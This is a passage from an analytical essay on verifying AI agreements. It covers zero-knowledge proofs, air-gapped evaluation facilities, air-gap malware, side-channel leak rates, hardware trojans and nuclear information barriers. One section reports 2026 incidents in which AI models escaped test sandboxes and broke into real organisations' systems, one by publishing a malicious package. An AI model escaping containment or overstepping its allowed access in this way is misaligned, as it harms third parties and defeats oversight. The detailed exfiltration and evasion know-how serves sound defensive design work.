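Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new figure is much lower mainly because it covers proofs of samples rather than of the whole training run. By the paper's numbers, proving one full step costs about $14,000 even when the prover checks only sampled entries. Proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. The budget covers ten full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks. That may be enough against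 a covert adversary who has to cheat often, but it would probably miss a violation confined to a few steps.

The estimate also depends on an assumed speed for the proofs, although the team did measure the cost of fixing the order of additions on a model with 7 billion parameters. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the stage in which a model learns from its errors, for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would start with a model of a million parameters, and say that failure could force them to redesign the whole protocol. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only part of their weights for each token. It therefore seems premature to call such verification "possible", though the paper makes a good case that the old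 cost estimate shouldn't rule it out.

### What stays outside the proof

A proof covers only the computation that the prover presents. Song describes it as a statement about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". The company could prove every answer from its declared servers while 100 hidden GPUs trained a forbidden model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that, without an outside witness, a prover could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never happened. The verifier would still need taps, and inspections to find undeclared machines and cables that bypass the taps.

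Proofs are also poorly suited to judging what a conversation was for. The parties could agree on a classifier, and the prover could prove that the classifier had labelled a conversation harmless. If the classifier were as large as Solberg's model and read 4,096 tokens once, the proof would add about a minute and a half per check. But an AI inspector that followed up suspicions might read and write a million tokens, which would take two and a half hours to prove at FlashProve's speed of 111 tokens a second. The real time would be longer, since FlashProve's figure is for passages of 1,024 tokens and the proving time per token rises with length. A proof can't cover a human assessor's judgment. Proving that a classifier ran correctly also doesn't make its verdict right, so false alarms would be as common as before.

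Failed checks would be hard to investigate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 unnoticed hardware errors in a large training run, and even an honest prover can't prove that a wrong result is right. To show that an error was accidental, the prover might have to let somebody examine the data. The parties might therefore want a small evaluation facility for disputes, even if proofs handled all the routine checks.

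### What would make plan B the better plan

Cankaya wants a system that the parties could deploy within weeks or months, without unproven technology. An air-gapped facility can run ordinary software on ordinary chips, including inspectors that have not been written yet. Zero-knowledge proofs still can't reproduce a large model's rounding with a practical amount of computation, and most of them reveal its architecture. He thinks an efficient proof system that solved both problems would remove the need for the facility.

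He doesn't say how little compute a proof would have to use, but his 1% target implies a rough limit. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 1% is 2,000 GPUs, which provide 48,000 GPU-hours a day. At 300 checks a day, each proof could use up to 160 GPU-hours. Integer proofs already need far less than one. But based on figures from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, proving a floating-point pass over 2,048 tokens by their 405-billion-parameter model would take about 3,500 GPU-hours, even with sampled entries. At that rate, the 2,000 GPUs could complete only about 14 checks a day and would need three weeks for 300. Completing 300 a day would require cutting the compute per proof about 22-fold. If the estimate holds up, this much compute per proof might be acceptable under an agreement that allows three weeks for each round of results.

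Linking each proof to the tap's record would add some work. The taps need a hash function that is fast in hardware, such as SHA-256, but proving such a hash takes about 100 times as much computation as proving one designed for use in proofs. For a group of 100 full-sized packets, the extra time would still be only about 18 seconds on one GPU at the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. The proof would also have to reassemble the packets into a request and an answer, which none of the timings above include.

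The parties could start with the facility and switch to zero-knowledge proofs later, because the hashes from the taps would work with both. As long as the prover kept the plaintext and settings for each computation, the verifier could then demand proofs about old records. A prover that rigged the facility to pass a false record would therefore risk being asked for a proof that it couldn't produce.

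## What has crossed air gaps and how much can leak

An evaluation facility is worth building only if its air gap holds. The gap can fail by letting something harmful in (intrusion) or letting a secret out (leakage).

A spy normally has to get malware into an isolated computer and data out of it, since the malware is of little use until the stolen files come back. In an evaluation facility, each party needs to cross the air gap in only one direction. A prover that wants a false pass has to get something in but doesn't need a reply. A verifier that wants the weights only has to get data out, because its own computers are already in the room.

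### How malware got into isolated networks

The best-known intrusion is Stuxnet, which attackers first installed at Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz in 2009. Analysts uncovered it in June 2010 and believe it did substantial damage to the country's nuclear programme. Stuxnet exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let malicious code on a USB drive run without any action by the user.

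Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces the Pentagon's fourteen months of embarrassment over a worm called agent.btz to a trip to a nearby kiosk for flash drives.

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malware then known to target isolated networks. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap and attacked Windows. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the feature that starts a program when someone plugs in a drive.

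Most of the 17 sets of malware let the attackers work remotely. The attackers first infected a computer with an internet connection, for example through an email attachment. When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive. When an employee carried the drive to the isolated network, the malware infected a machine there, collected files and hid them on the drive. Once the drive was back in the connected computer, the malware sent the files to the attackers. In about half of the sets, data could only travel out of the isolated network, so the attackers couldn't send new commands.

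A rarer type involved no connected computer. ESET concluded that, in those cases, someone on site probably prepared the drive, ran the malware and took the files away.

Ramsay, which steals Word documents and similar files, was one of four sets of malware for air-gapped networks that came to light in the first half of 2020. SecurityWeek reports that researchers attribute it with high confidence to DarkHotel, a state-backed group. Another group, GoldenJackal, spied on governments and diplomats in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. Securitricks' *Mind the (air) gap* (2024) reports that it used one set of tools in 2019 and a more modular set from 2022 to 2024. The first set included a program that delivered software by USB drive and another that collected files. ESET (2024) observed that only well-resourced groups like these had built such malware, because attacking an isolated network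 takes far more effort than attacking a connected one.

The method has hardly changed since Stuxnet. In December 2025, researchers at the security firm Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a North Korean group. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes an attack that again began with Windows shortcut files. *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that the group used six tools, five of them previously unknown, and passed commands to isolated machines on removable media.

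An infected USB drive can reach air-gapped systems without a sophisticated attacker, as a case in Japan shows. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) reports the findings that the Japanese army published in September 2026. A soldier had brought in a USB drive against army rules, and a regional headquarters registered it as official equipment during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems cut off from the internet, and skipped the virus check that the rules required for each use. The army detected malware on the drive in February 2025. The malware could only copy itself, and the army found no sign that it had spread or that data had leaked. Investigators never established where the drive came from.

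### What a guarded facility would stop

Most of the known malware would fail at a guarded evaluation facility. If the machines have no usable USB ports and guards search everyone who enters, nobody can carry a drive between the facility and an office computer. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, says attackers exploit outdated systems and poor employee habits despite an air gap (ESET). A facility with three racks and a handful of staff can control both better than an army headquarters can in an emergency.

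However, the facility has to accept files, because the prover delivers plaintext for every check and the parties bring in new screening programs. Those files could carry malware in, as an infected drive would. For example, a dishonest prover might craft a record that exploits a flaw in the software that reassembles the traffic. The same record would have to work against all three clusters, which is another reason to run different software on each wherever possible.

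Attacks with a helper on site are more relevant to the facility than remote ones, because both parties have a legitimate reason to send people into the room. Guards who watch one another can make such attacks risky, but they can do little about equipment that was secretly altered at the factory.

ESET's survey also covers only malware that has been discovered. Security companies discover most malware through reports that their products send back over the internet, which isolated computers don't send. Several of the 17 sets were active for years before anyone exposed them, and three are known only from leaked documents. The survey may also exaggerate the role of USB drives, because investigators can examine a drive afterwards, but a radio signal leaves no trace. The absence of malware for other operating systems may just reflect what the victims were using, so it doesn't show that those systems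 are safe.

### Test environments that were not sealed

In 2026 several AI models reached real systems from test environments that their developers had thought were closed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 of the company's own cybersecurity test runs, which found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were asked to find a hidden piece of information by attacking a fictional company, and were told that they had no internet access. The test machines did have access, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor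 Irregular, the firm that built the environment, had noticed.

In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The affected organisations had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic has since notified all of them.

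Anthropic's first search missed some relevant records. In August it found a fourth case, from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic came to regard the models' behaviour as misaligned, because they acted recklessly and dismissed evidence that the internet was real. But Anthropic also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

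Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had depended mostly on one safeguard, which was setting up the test environment correctly. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision and with no internet connection.

Anthropic and Irregular trusted each other and both wanted the environment closed, yet the connection stayed open for months. Rivals running an evaluation facility would have more reason to check, but they could make the same mistake if they relied on a diagram or a software setting. Before each round of checks, inspectors should follow every cable to its end and try to send a signal out. Physical isolation would also have contained OpenAI's models, because a model that gets out of its test environment through a software flaw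 still needs some kind of connection to reach another company.

### How fast secrets can leak

A computer without a network connection still gives off radio waves, heat and sound, and its power draw varies. Each of these can act as a side channel. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects the speeds laboratories have achieved over such channels. The last column of the table below gives the time each channel would need to send a terabyte of weights, or 8 × 10^12 bits, without interruption.

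| Channel | Bits per second | Distance | Conditions | Time for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips | 300,000 | Point-blank | Ordinary hardware running malicious software | 10 months |
| Radio from memory chips | 100,000 | Through 15 cm of concrete | The same | 2.5 years |
| Ultrasound in air | 800,000 | 0.7 m | Purpose-built transmitter and receiver | 4 months |
| Ultrasound in air | 180,000 | 6 m | The same | 17 months |
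| Ultrasound in steel | 17.4 million | 63.5 mm | Devices fixed to clean, flat metal | 5 days |
| Power line | 1,000 | Along the cable | Malicious software that varies the processor's power use | 250 years |
| Magnetic field | 40 | 1.5 m, through a Faraday cage | Malicious software that varies the processor's workload | 6,300 years |
| Magnetic field | 5 | 12.5 cm, through a Faraday bag | Laboratory demonstration | 51,000 years |

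Hidden hardware could leak data much faster over some of these channels. MIRI expects a concealed power-line modem to send at least several megabits per second, because household versions already exist.

In 2020 researchers pointed a telescope at a hanging light bulb and recovered a conversation from tiny changes in its brightness. In a 2015 experiment called BitWhisper, neighbouring computers signalled to each other with heat, but temperature changes too slowly to carry much data. New channels keep appearing. Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, reports a technique that signals through USB power, for example by changing how a phone charges.

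Most of these channels need malicious software or hardware on the isolated machine and a receiver nearby. Getting the malicious software or hardware in may be the harder part in an office, but in an evaluation facility the prover has to assume it is already there, because the verifier supplies one of the clusters. The prover's protection therefore depends much more on keeping receivers away. If the facility is on the prover's premises, an inspector would have to carry a receiver in or hide one there. A power cable is more worrying because it can carry a signal well beyond the room.

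In 2021 ESET knew of no confirmed attack that had used such a channel, although people had alleged some. It therefore advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. That advice suits most organisations but may be less useful to an evaluation facility. A thief who can't use a drive has more reason to try radio or sound, and may be a state with years to prepare.

### Shielding, filters and noise

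The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets an upper limit on how fast any channel can carry data:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. A defender can narrow the band with filters, weaken the signal with shielding or add noise by jamming.

Filters alone may not stop data from leaking through power cables. Commercial filters block high frequencies but typically let through a band of several kilohertz. A band 10 kilohertz wide can carry 10,000 bits a second if the signal is as strong as the noise, and about 66,600 if the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. MIRI counts 64 such cables for a group of eight server racks, so together they could carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits a second. Adding noise to the remaining band could reduce this to tens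 of bits a second per cable. At 20 bits a second per cable, the group would leak about 1.3 kilobits a second.

Radio covers a much wider band. To limit leakage over a 1-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit a second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal at the receiver. Some enclosures built to a US intelligence standard weaken radio signals by a factor of about 10 billion. But AI racks need openings for air, power, water and fibre, which are hard to seal that well. MIRI therefore suggests a cheaper metal enclosure whose openings lead through passages with at least two right-angle bends, with a jammer inside the enclosure. Slowly changing magnetic fields can get through the metal, but their low frequency limits how much data they can carry.

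Sound needs different barriers. A single metal panel reflects more than 99.99% of airborne ultrasound, and gaps of air between racks and vibration mounts under them stop most of the sound that would travel through solids. Cooling water can carry both sound and electrical signals. The defender can interrupt the sound by letting the water fall through open air into a transparent tank, and drain off the electrical signals by grounding the water in the tank. The transparent tank also makes it harder to hide a cable in the pipes.

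The defender can run a jammer and still use sensors to detect hidden transmitters. It can pause the noise briefly to listen, or subtract the noise from what the sensors pick up, since it knows exactly what the jammer is sending. In tests with ordinary radios, subtraction has reduced the defender's own noise by a factor of about 8,000. A hidden transmitter then has to keep its signal too weak for the sensors to detect, which makes the signal easier to drown out.

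In MIRI's design, the verifier supplies the jammers because the prover is suspected of sending hidden messages. The prover may object that noise it can't predict could be a coded message, but the enclosure would keep most of the noise inside. The verifier could also commit in advance to the random numbers used to generate the noise and reveal them later, so that the prover could check them against a recording of the noise. In the evaluation facility, the verifier is suspected of leaking data, so the prover should run the jammers there.

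MIRI expects the parts to cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster they protect, but this estimate comes from a three-week study. It recommends that the parties build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design. MIRI is also unsure whether even taking servers apart would reliably expose the best-hidden hardware.

### Different limits for the servers and the facility

At 1 kilobit a second, a terabyte of weights would take

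8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^3 = 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years.

At about 1,000 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it, so leaking the key would be as damaging as leaking the whole terabyte of weights.

MIRI considers a leak of a few kilobits a second tolerable around the prover's servers, where the concern is hidden workloads. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data much faster than that. Even moving the finished weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years at 5 kilobits a second.

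Small leaks can add up, though. A cluster of 100,000 chips contains about 174 of the eight-rack groups that MIRI uses in its example. If each group leaked 1 kilobit a second and the signals also got through the building's outer barrier, a terabyte could leak out in about a year and a half. The parties would have to limit the building's total leakage as well as each group's.

Text is also much smaller than weights. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token takes at most 17.6 bits, so a leak of 1 kilobit a second can carry about 57 tokens a second, or 4.9 million a day. That is a negligible share of the roughly 17 trillion tokens a day that a cluster of this size produces, but 4.9 million tokens could hold a lot of hacking instructions or military plans. MIRI calls such rates "borderline useless" for hidden distributed inference. That seems right for running a commercial service, but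 too optimistic if the concern is a few valuable answers. A leak of this size is therefore easier to accept under a rule against secret training than under a rule against particular uses.

In the evaluation facility, the verifier may want only a small amount of data. A page of text describing a training method is about 24,000 bits, which would take 24 seconds to send at 1 kilobit a second. Even the magnetic channel that got through a Faraday cage at 40 bits a second could send the page in ten minutes and a key in six seconds. The cage would have to be combined with distance, noise and searches for receivers.

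A side channel can leak at most its rate multiplied by the time the machine holds the secret. A device that leaked one bit an hour would leak a whole 256-bit key within 11 days. Wiping the machines after every check would end the leak early, unless they had hidden memory that survived the wipe.

For a one-hour check, a limit of ten leaked bits would be 360,000 times stricter than a limit of 1 kilobit a second. The stricter limit would probably be impractical for a hall full of AI servers, but a facility with three racks can use a much better enclosure. It might also run on batteries during a check, so that no live power cable crossed the wall. Nobody has shown that such a room could meet the limit against a state that had built some of the computers inside.

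### Verdicts and deliberate faults

The verdict would still have to leave the facility even if every side channel were closed. The sanitised exit can remove signals hidden in the verdict, but the choice between pass and fail can also carry information.

A verdict with two possible values carries at most one bit. The verdict of an honest test usually carries much less, because the prover expects a pass. A dishonest test can use the full bit, for instance by failing every model with more than 100 layers. Twenty well-chosen tests of this kind could single out one possibility among about a million. The clusters run only programs that both parties have signed, so the prover can refuse to sign such a test if it recognises what the test does.

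Deliberate faults can leak data even when the test is honest. Suppose the verifier's cluster reads a secret key and spoils a check whenever the next bit of the key is 1. The verifier could then read the key from the pattern of blocked verdicts. At 300 checks a day, a 256-bit key would leak within a day. But about half of the checks would fail, so the prover would soon notice.

The budget for faults that Cankaya proposes would limit this leak. He counts each deliberate fault as one bit. That is correct for a single check, but a rare fault can carry more than one bit because it also matters which check fails. If the budget allows up to three faults in 300 checks, the number of possible patterns is

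1 + 300 + 44,850 + 4,455,100 = 4,500,251

which is enough to encode about 22 bits. If the parties allowed three faults every day, the verifier could extract about 660 bits in a month, or more than two keys. If they allowed only three in the whole month, with its 9,000 checks, it could extract about 37 bits.

A budget also has to allow for accidental failures. If one check in 1,000 fails by accident, there will be about nine failures a month, and a limit of three will trigger an investigation almost every month. If only one in 10,000 fails, accidents will exceed the limit about once in six years. The parties would need to know how reliable the machines are before they set the budget, and if the machines are unreliable, they would have to set a higher limit and accept more leakage.

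They could also make each fault less informative. If the facility reran a failed check before reporting it, most accidental faults would disappear, and the verifier would have to spoil the repeat as well. If it released one combined verdict for all 300 records, a day's result would carry at most one bit, although a failure would no longer show which record was responsible. The facility should also release the verdict at a fixed time, since its timing can carry information, as Cankaya notes. A device able to send the verdict at any second within an hour could convey almost 12 bits through the timing.

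Encryption keys are fairly easy to protect from such slow leaks. The prover can use a new key for each delivery, and a thief who learns 37 bits of a 256-bit key still can't guess the other 219. Short facts about the model are harder to protect. The number of layers, if no more than 128, fits into seven bits, and the prover can't change it after a leak without training a new model.

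## Whether rivals can trust the same equipment

An air gap limits what a machine can leak, but it can't prevent false answers from a machine built to give them. Nuclear arms control has the longest record of rivals trying to solve this problem with a device both sides could accept.

Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, an inspector may want to confirm that the object is a real warhead by measuring its gamma rays. The full measurement would reveal how much plutonium or uranium the warhead contains and how its parts are arranged, which nuclear states keep secret. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and shows the inspector only a pass or fail. The evaluation facility is in effect a very large information barrier, with model weights in place of the warhead.

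*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that such a device has to pass two tests. For the first, called certification, the host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the device can't leak anything, even when it malfunctions. For the second, called authentication, the inspector must be sure that the result reflects a true measurement and that the host hasn't built in a hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser concluded that no device had passed both tests after about thirty years of research.

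### CIVET, TRIS and the IBX

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET) in 1988 and had a prototype in the early 1990s. Its designers tried to make everything easy to examine. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a single custom circuit board with an ordinary Intel processor and no operating system. All the software was on removable memory cards. The inspecting side supplied a card with check codes for the program, and the processor stopped if any instruction failed the check. US teams used CIVET on warheads and warhead components in government exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999).

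A team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics then studied the design. The team liked the simple hardware and detailed documentation, but was wary of memory chips disguised as capacitors and of hidden batteries that could power them. It also pointed out that CIVET relied on commercial compilers and software libraries for which no description was available. A compiler turns the code people write into instructions for the processor. Vanier and colleagues wanted each side to compile the program separately and compare the results byte by byte. But both sides would use the same compiler, so any back door it inserted would be in both copies, and the comparison would not reveal it.

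Sandia National Laboratories built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) around two computers in a welded steel box. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) explain in *Trusted Radiation Identification System* that one computer handles the secret measurement and the other runs the keypad and display. The first computer reduces the measurement to 17 numbers and compares them with a template, a stored measurement of a reference item. A steel plate separates the two computers, which communicate by light through pinholes. During a measurement they can exchange only numbered codes, each standing for a fixed command or message.

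The inspector can check the box with a scanner in about ten minutes. The random crystal pattern in the welds identifies the box, and the scan also shows whether anyone has drilled into it. To check the software, the inspector types in a number, and each computer hashes its software together with that number. The inspector then compares the results with those from an identical machine known to have the right software.

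These checks did not cover everything. Weber, Strother and colleagues report in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that the component that digitised the detector's signal was outside the protected box. A logic chip inside the box also contained data that the software check missed. Sandia completed a second version in 2011. In *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) describe a third version, which keeps the division between two computers.

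Princeton's Information Barrier Experimental (IBX) was meant to be cheap enough for many groups to build and attack. The prototype cost $700 and used a small commercial computer called the Red Pitaya. Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser (2021), in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, tested it on laboratory radiation sources instead of warheads. The valid item was a cobalt source, and the invalid item was the cobalt source plus a weak caesium source that raised the total count by about 7%. The IBX reliably distinguished the two in 50 one-minute measurements of each. The test showed that cheap equipment could measure well enough, but the Red Pitaya's circuit design was partly secret, so an inspector still couldn't check the whole machine.

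### Who supplies the machine

Under the INF and START treaties on nuclear missiles, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. Seager and colleagues argue that this wouldn't work for measurements that reveal a warhead's design, because protecting the design matters more than convincing the inspector. They conclude that the host has to supply the equipment. The inspector then has to trust a machine from the party it suspects. Alexander Glaser, who worked on the IBX, says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who also controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

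If the inspector took the machine home after the inspection to look for a hidden switch, the host would worry that it had stored the measurement. Random selection avoids this problem. The host supplies several identical units, and the inspector picks one for use and others to take apart. The dismantled units have never been near a warhead, so the host has no reason to keep them. Vanier and colleagues suggest this method for CIVET's chips.

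The table shows the odds if the host supplies ten units and the inspector randomly picks one to use and three to dismantle.

| Rigged units among the ten | Chance that the inspector dismantles a rigged unit | Chance that a rigged unit goes into use undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

A host who wants to cheat does best by rigging two units, but is then four times as likely to be caught as to succeed, which should deter a covert adversary. The same method would work for network taps and for the small machines that compare results in an evaluation facility, since the prover could let the verifier take home any unit that had never held the prover's data.

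The host might still swap the chosen unit on its way to the site, so the inspector must be able to recognise it. Harack and colleagues mention that chips can be identified cheaply by applying adhesive glitter and photographing the pattern.

The odds in the table also hold only if the inspector recognises a rigged unit after taking it apart. If the sabotage is in the chip's design, every unit will contain it, so finding it depends on whether the laboratory can see the change, not on how many units the inspector dismantles.

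### Sabotage inside the silicon

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. A laboratory can look for one by stripping the chip layer by layer, photographing it with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. This destroys the chip, but it reliably reveals extra wires and transistors.

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, designed a trojan that adds no circuitry to the chip. Manufacturers control how a transistor behaves by doping it, or adding small amounts of other elements to the silicon. Swapping one type of dopant for another in a few places can make part of a circuit give the same output whatever its input, without changing the wiring.

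Becker and colleagues applied this to a design based on the random-number generator in some Intel processors. The generator is supposed to produce numbers with 128 unpredictable bits, but the trojan could reduce this to any number the attacker chose. The output still passed the generator's built-in test and a standard set of statistical tests. If only 32 bits were unpredictable, an attacker who knew about the trojan could find an encryption key by trying about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

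In 2014 Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues made a chip that used the same trick as this type of trojan. Their paper, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that an electron microscope could distinguish all the relevant combinations of dopants, though they had to photograph a layer with finer detail, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. Cankaya is therefore too pessimistic in describing this type of trojan as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, and in citing it as a reason to give up on chips that rivals both trust.

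*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to hide a trojan. Chip designers build circuits from a library of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one logical operation. The team looked for cells that do different things but look the same in electron microscope images. Most of the lookalikes were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it.

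They then worked out how to sabotage a small open-source processor, though they did not manufacture it. In a version for a 28-nanometre production process, swapping two cells made the processor treat every program as having the highest level of access. Their images wouldn't have revealed the swap. Imaging that shows dopants might, but they expect it to be extremely expensive for a whole chip.

Designers who know about this trojan in advance can defend against it by leaving out the lookalike cells, which Dorschel and colleagues found has a negligible effect on the design's size and speed. But they considered only an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another, and they acknowledge that no practical defence exists against a factory that can make any change.

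### Keeping the shared device simple

One response is to share only devices simple enough for both sides to inspect completely. Harack and colleagues propose verification hardware with a narrow purpose, which could be much simpler than an AI chip. The parties could publish the design, watch the devices being made and dismantle randomly chosen units.

Older production lines make larger features, which seems to make inspection easier, but the choice of cells matters too. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of indistinguishable cells in the 28-nanometre library, one pair each in the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries, and none in the 65-nanometre library.

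The second IBX device, the IBX II, takes simplicity much further by running on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed it and rebuilt its whole circuit. Kütt and Glaser argue that nobody designing a processor in the 1970s would have added a back door for a type of inspection that didn't exist yet. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and in 150 measurements of each item, the device clearly distinguished a valid radiation source from an invalid one.

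Choosing an old processor does not rule out tampering, because a manufacturer still produces this one and a state could pass off an altered new chip as an old one. Kütt and Glaser therefore want to check the circuit with X-rays or confirm the chip's age.

However, their approach works because a warhead check needs very little computing. The IBX II reduces each measurement to 12 numbers. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. Even if the Apple's processor could do one of these operations every clock cycle, which it can't, each token would take almost four and a half hours.

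Simple shared devices are realistic only for tasks such as comparing bits or checking signatures. Even a network tap is hard to simplify. Cankaya points out that its optical receiver needs a sophisticated signal-processing chip to turn light into bits, and says that making such chips secure enough for even one country's security agencies takes years.

### Comparing machines from each side

Cankaya prefers to compare the verdicts of each party's own computers rather than look for a processor that both sides trust. The parties still share a few optical parts, but these contain no logic that could be rigged.

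AI records suit this method better than warheads do, because a fibre splitter can give every computer the same bits, whereas two radiation detectors never record exactly the same thing.

The weakness is that machines from different suppliers may share a flaw. They might contain memory from the same factory, or run software that came from the same compiler. As an illustration, suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of subverting either of two computers, and a fifth of the flaws that would let it into one are also in the other. Its chance of subverting both is then

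0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.028

or 2.8%, compared with 1% if the computers had no flaws in common. Adding a third computer with the same shared flaws could not reduce the chance below 2%. Replacing the shared parts would do more good than adding computers.

Different chips may round numbers differently, so an honest record could pass on one and fail on another. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that gets identical results from several models of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of the arithmetic and using more precise numbers. But the parties would need identical results on chips from rival countries' suppliers. Otherwise, they would have to choose between computers that match reliably and computers that fail independently.

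### Proving the software correct

Some software has to be the same on every computer, including the program that screens records for violations. If that program has a flaw, all the computers can produce the same wrong verdict even if nobody has tampered with them.

Formal verification can rule out some of these flaws by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Cankaya thinks that only formally verified logic can withstand every kind of software attack, and that it is feasible only for very small systems. Proving the security of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

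Such a proof can show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That would be useful for the software that reassembles network traffic, which someone could otherwise attack with a specially crafted record. The verifier wouldn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because it could check the proof with its own software.

The parties would still have to agree on what to prove. They can define a memory error precisely, but nobody can define a conversation that helps a fraudster as precisely, so a proof can't show that the screening program judges conversations correctly. A proof about source code also doesn't rule out a back door that the compiler inserts, unless the proof covers the compiled program as well. And the proof holds only if the processor follows its instructions, which a hardware trojan can prevent. Formal verification works best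 alongside computers from different suppliers, because it reduces the flaws in the software they share.

### When the machines disagree

Settling disagreements among three computers by majority vote would make cheating much easier than requiring all three to agree. A prover that controls one computer would need to subvert only one of the other two, rather than both. If it had an independent 10% chance with each, it would succeed 19% of the time under majority vote, compared with 1% if all three had to agree. A verifier that wants to smuggle out stolen data in a false verdict would gain the same advantage. The parties should therefore keep the rule that all the computers must agree. If one disagrees with the other two, they should inspect it first for a fault but not overrule it.

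They could start by running the record again. If accidents spoil one run in 10,000 and are independent of each other, the same computer would fail twice in a row by accident in only one of 100 million pairs of runs. A second failure therefore suggests a lasting defect or sabotage. A successful second run is less informative, since a saboteur could design a machine to fail once and then work normally.

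Next, the parties could try an identical spare computer kept in the facility. If the spare also fails, the problem is probably in the design or the software. If it works, something has probably happened to the first machine. They could check that machine's software with a method like the one used for TRIS.

The Russian experts who studied CIVET recommended testing it with unclassified samples whose properties both sides knew, some of which should pass and some fail. For AI, the samples could be a public model and invented conversations. None of these would be secret, so engineers from both sides could connect any instruments they liked to the equipment. A rigged machine might detect the samples and process them correctly, so the samples should look as much like real records as possible.

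Taking the machine apart would come last, because the prover would probably insist on wiping it first, which could destroy the evidence.

Even a complete examination may not reveal whether a fault was deliberate. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write harmful code that looks innocent, and in 2015 the task was to sabotage the software of an imaginary information barrier. If an investigator finds such a flaw in real software, the programmer can call it a mistake.

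Cankaya wants investigations to reveal more information in stages until they establish either a technical error or malice. But some cases will stay ambiguous, and a procedure that has to end with one of those two answers would encourage investigators to guess. Cankaya also warns against escalating a dispute on ambiguous technical evidence, citing the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example.

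Making each party responsible for the machines it supplies would be safer, whatever caused the fault. That party would have to replace a faulty machine, and the failure would count towards its agreed limit. The prover would still have the original record and the verifier the hash, so the replacement could repeat the check and show whether the prover had complied, even if nobody found out why the first machine failed.

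## What isolation costs in flexibility, time and money

When a server fails in an ordinary data centre, a technician can replace it the same day and an engineer can install the software remotely. In an evaluation facility, the other side's guards will want to inspect the new machine before the owner brings it in, and nobody can set it up remotely. Parties who agreed that the facility was secure might still reject it as too slow or too expensive.

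### Jobs that need two approvals

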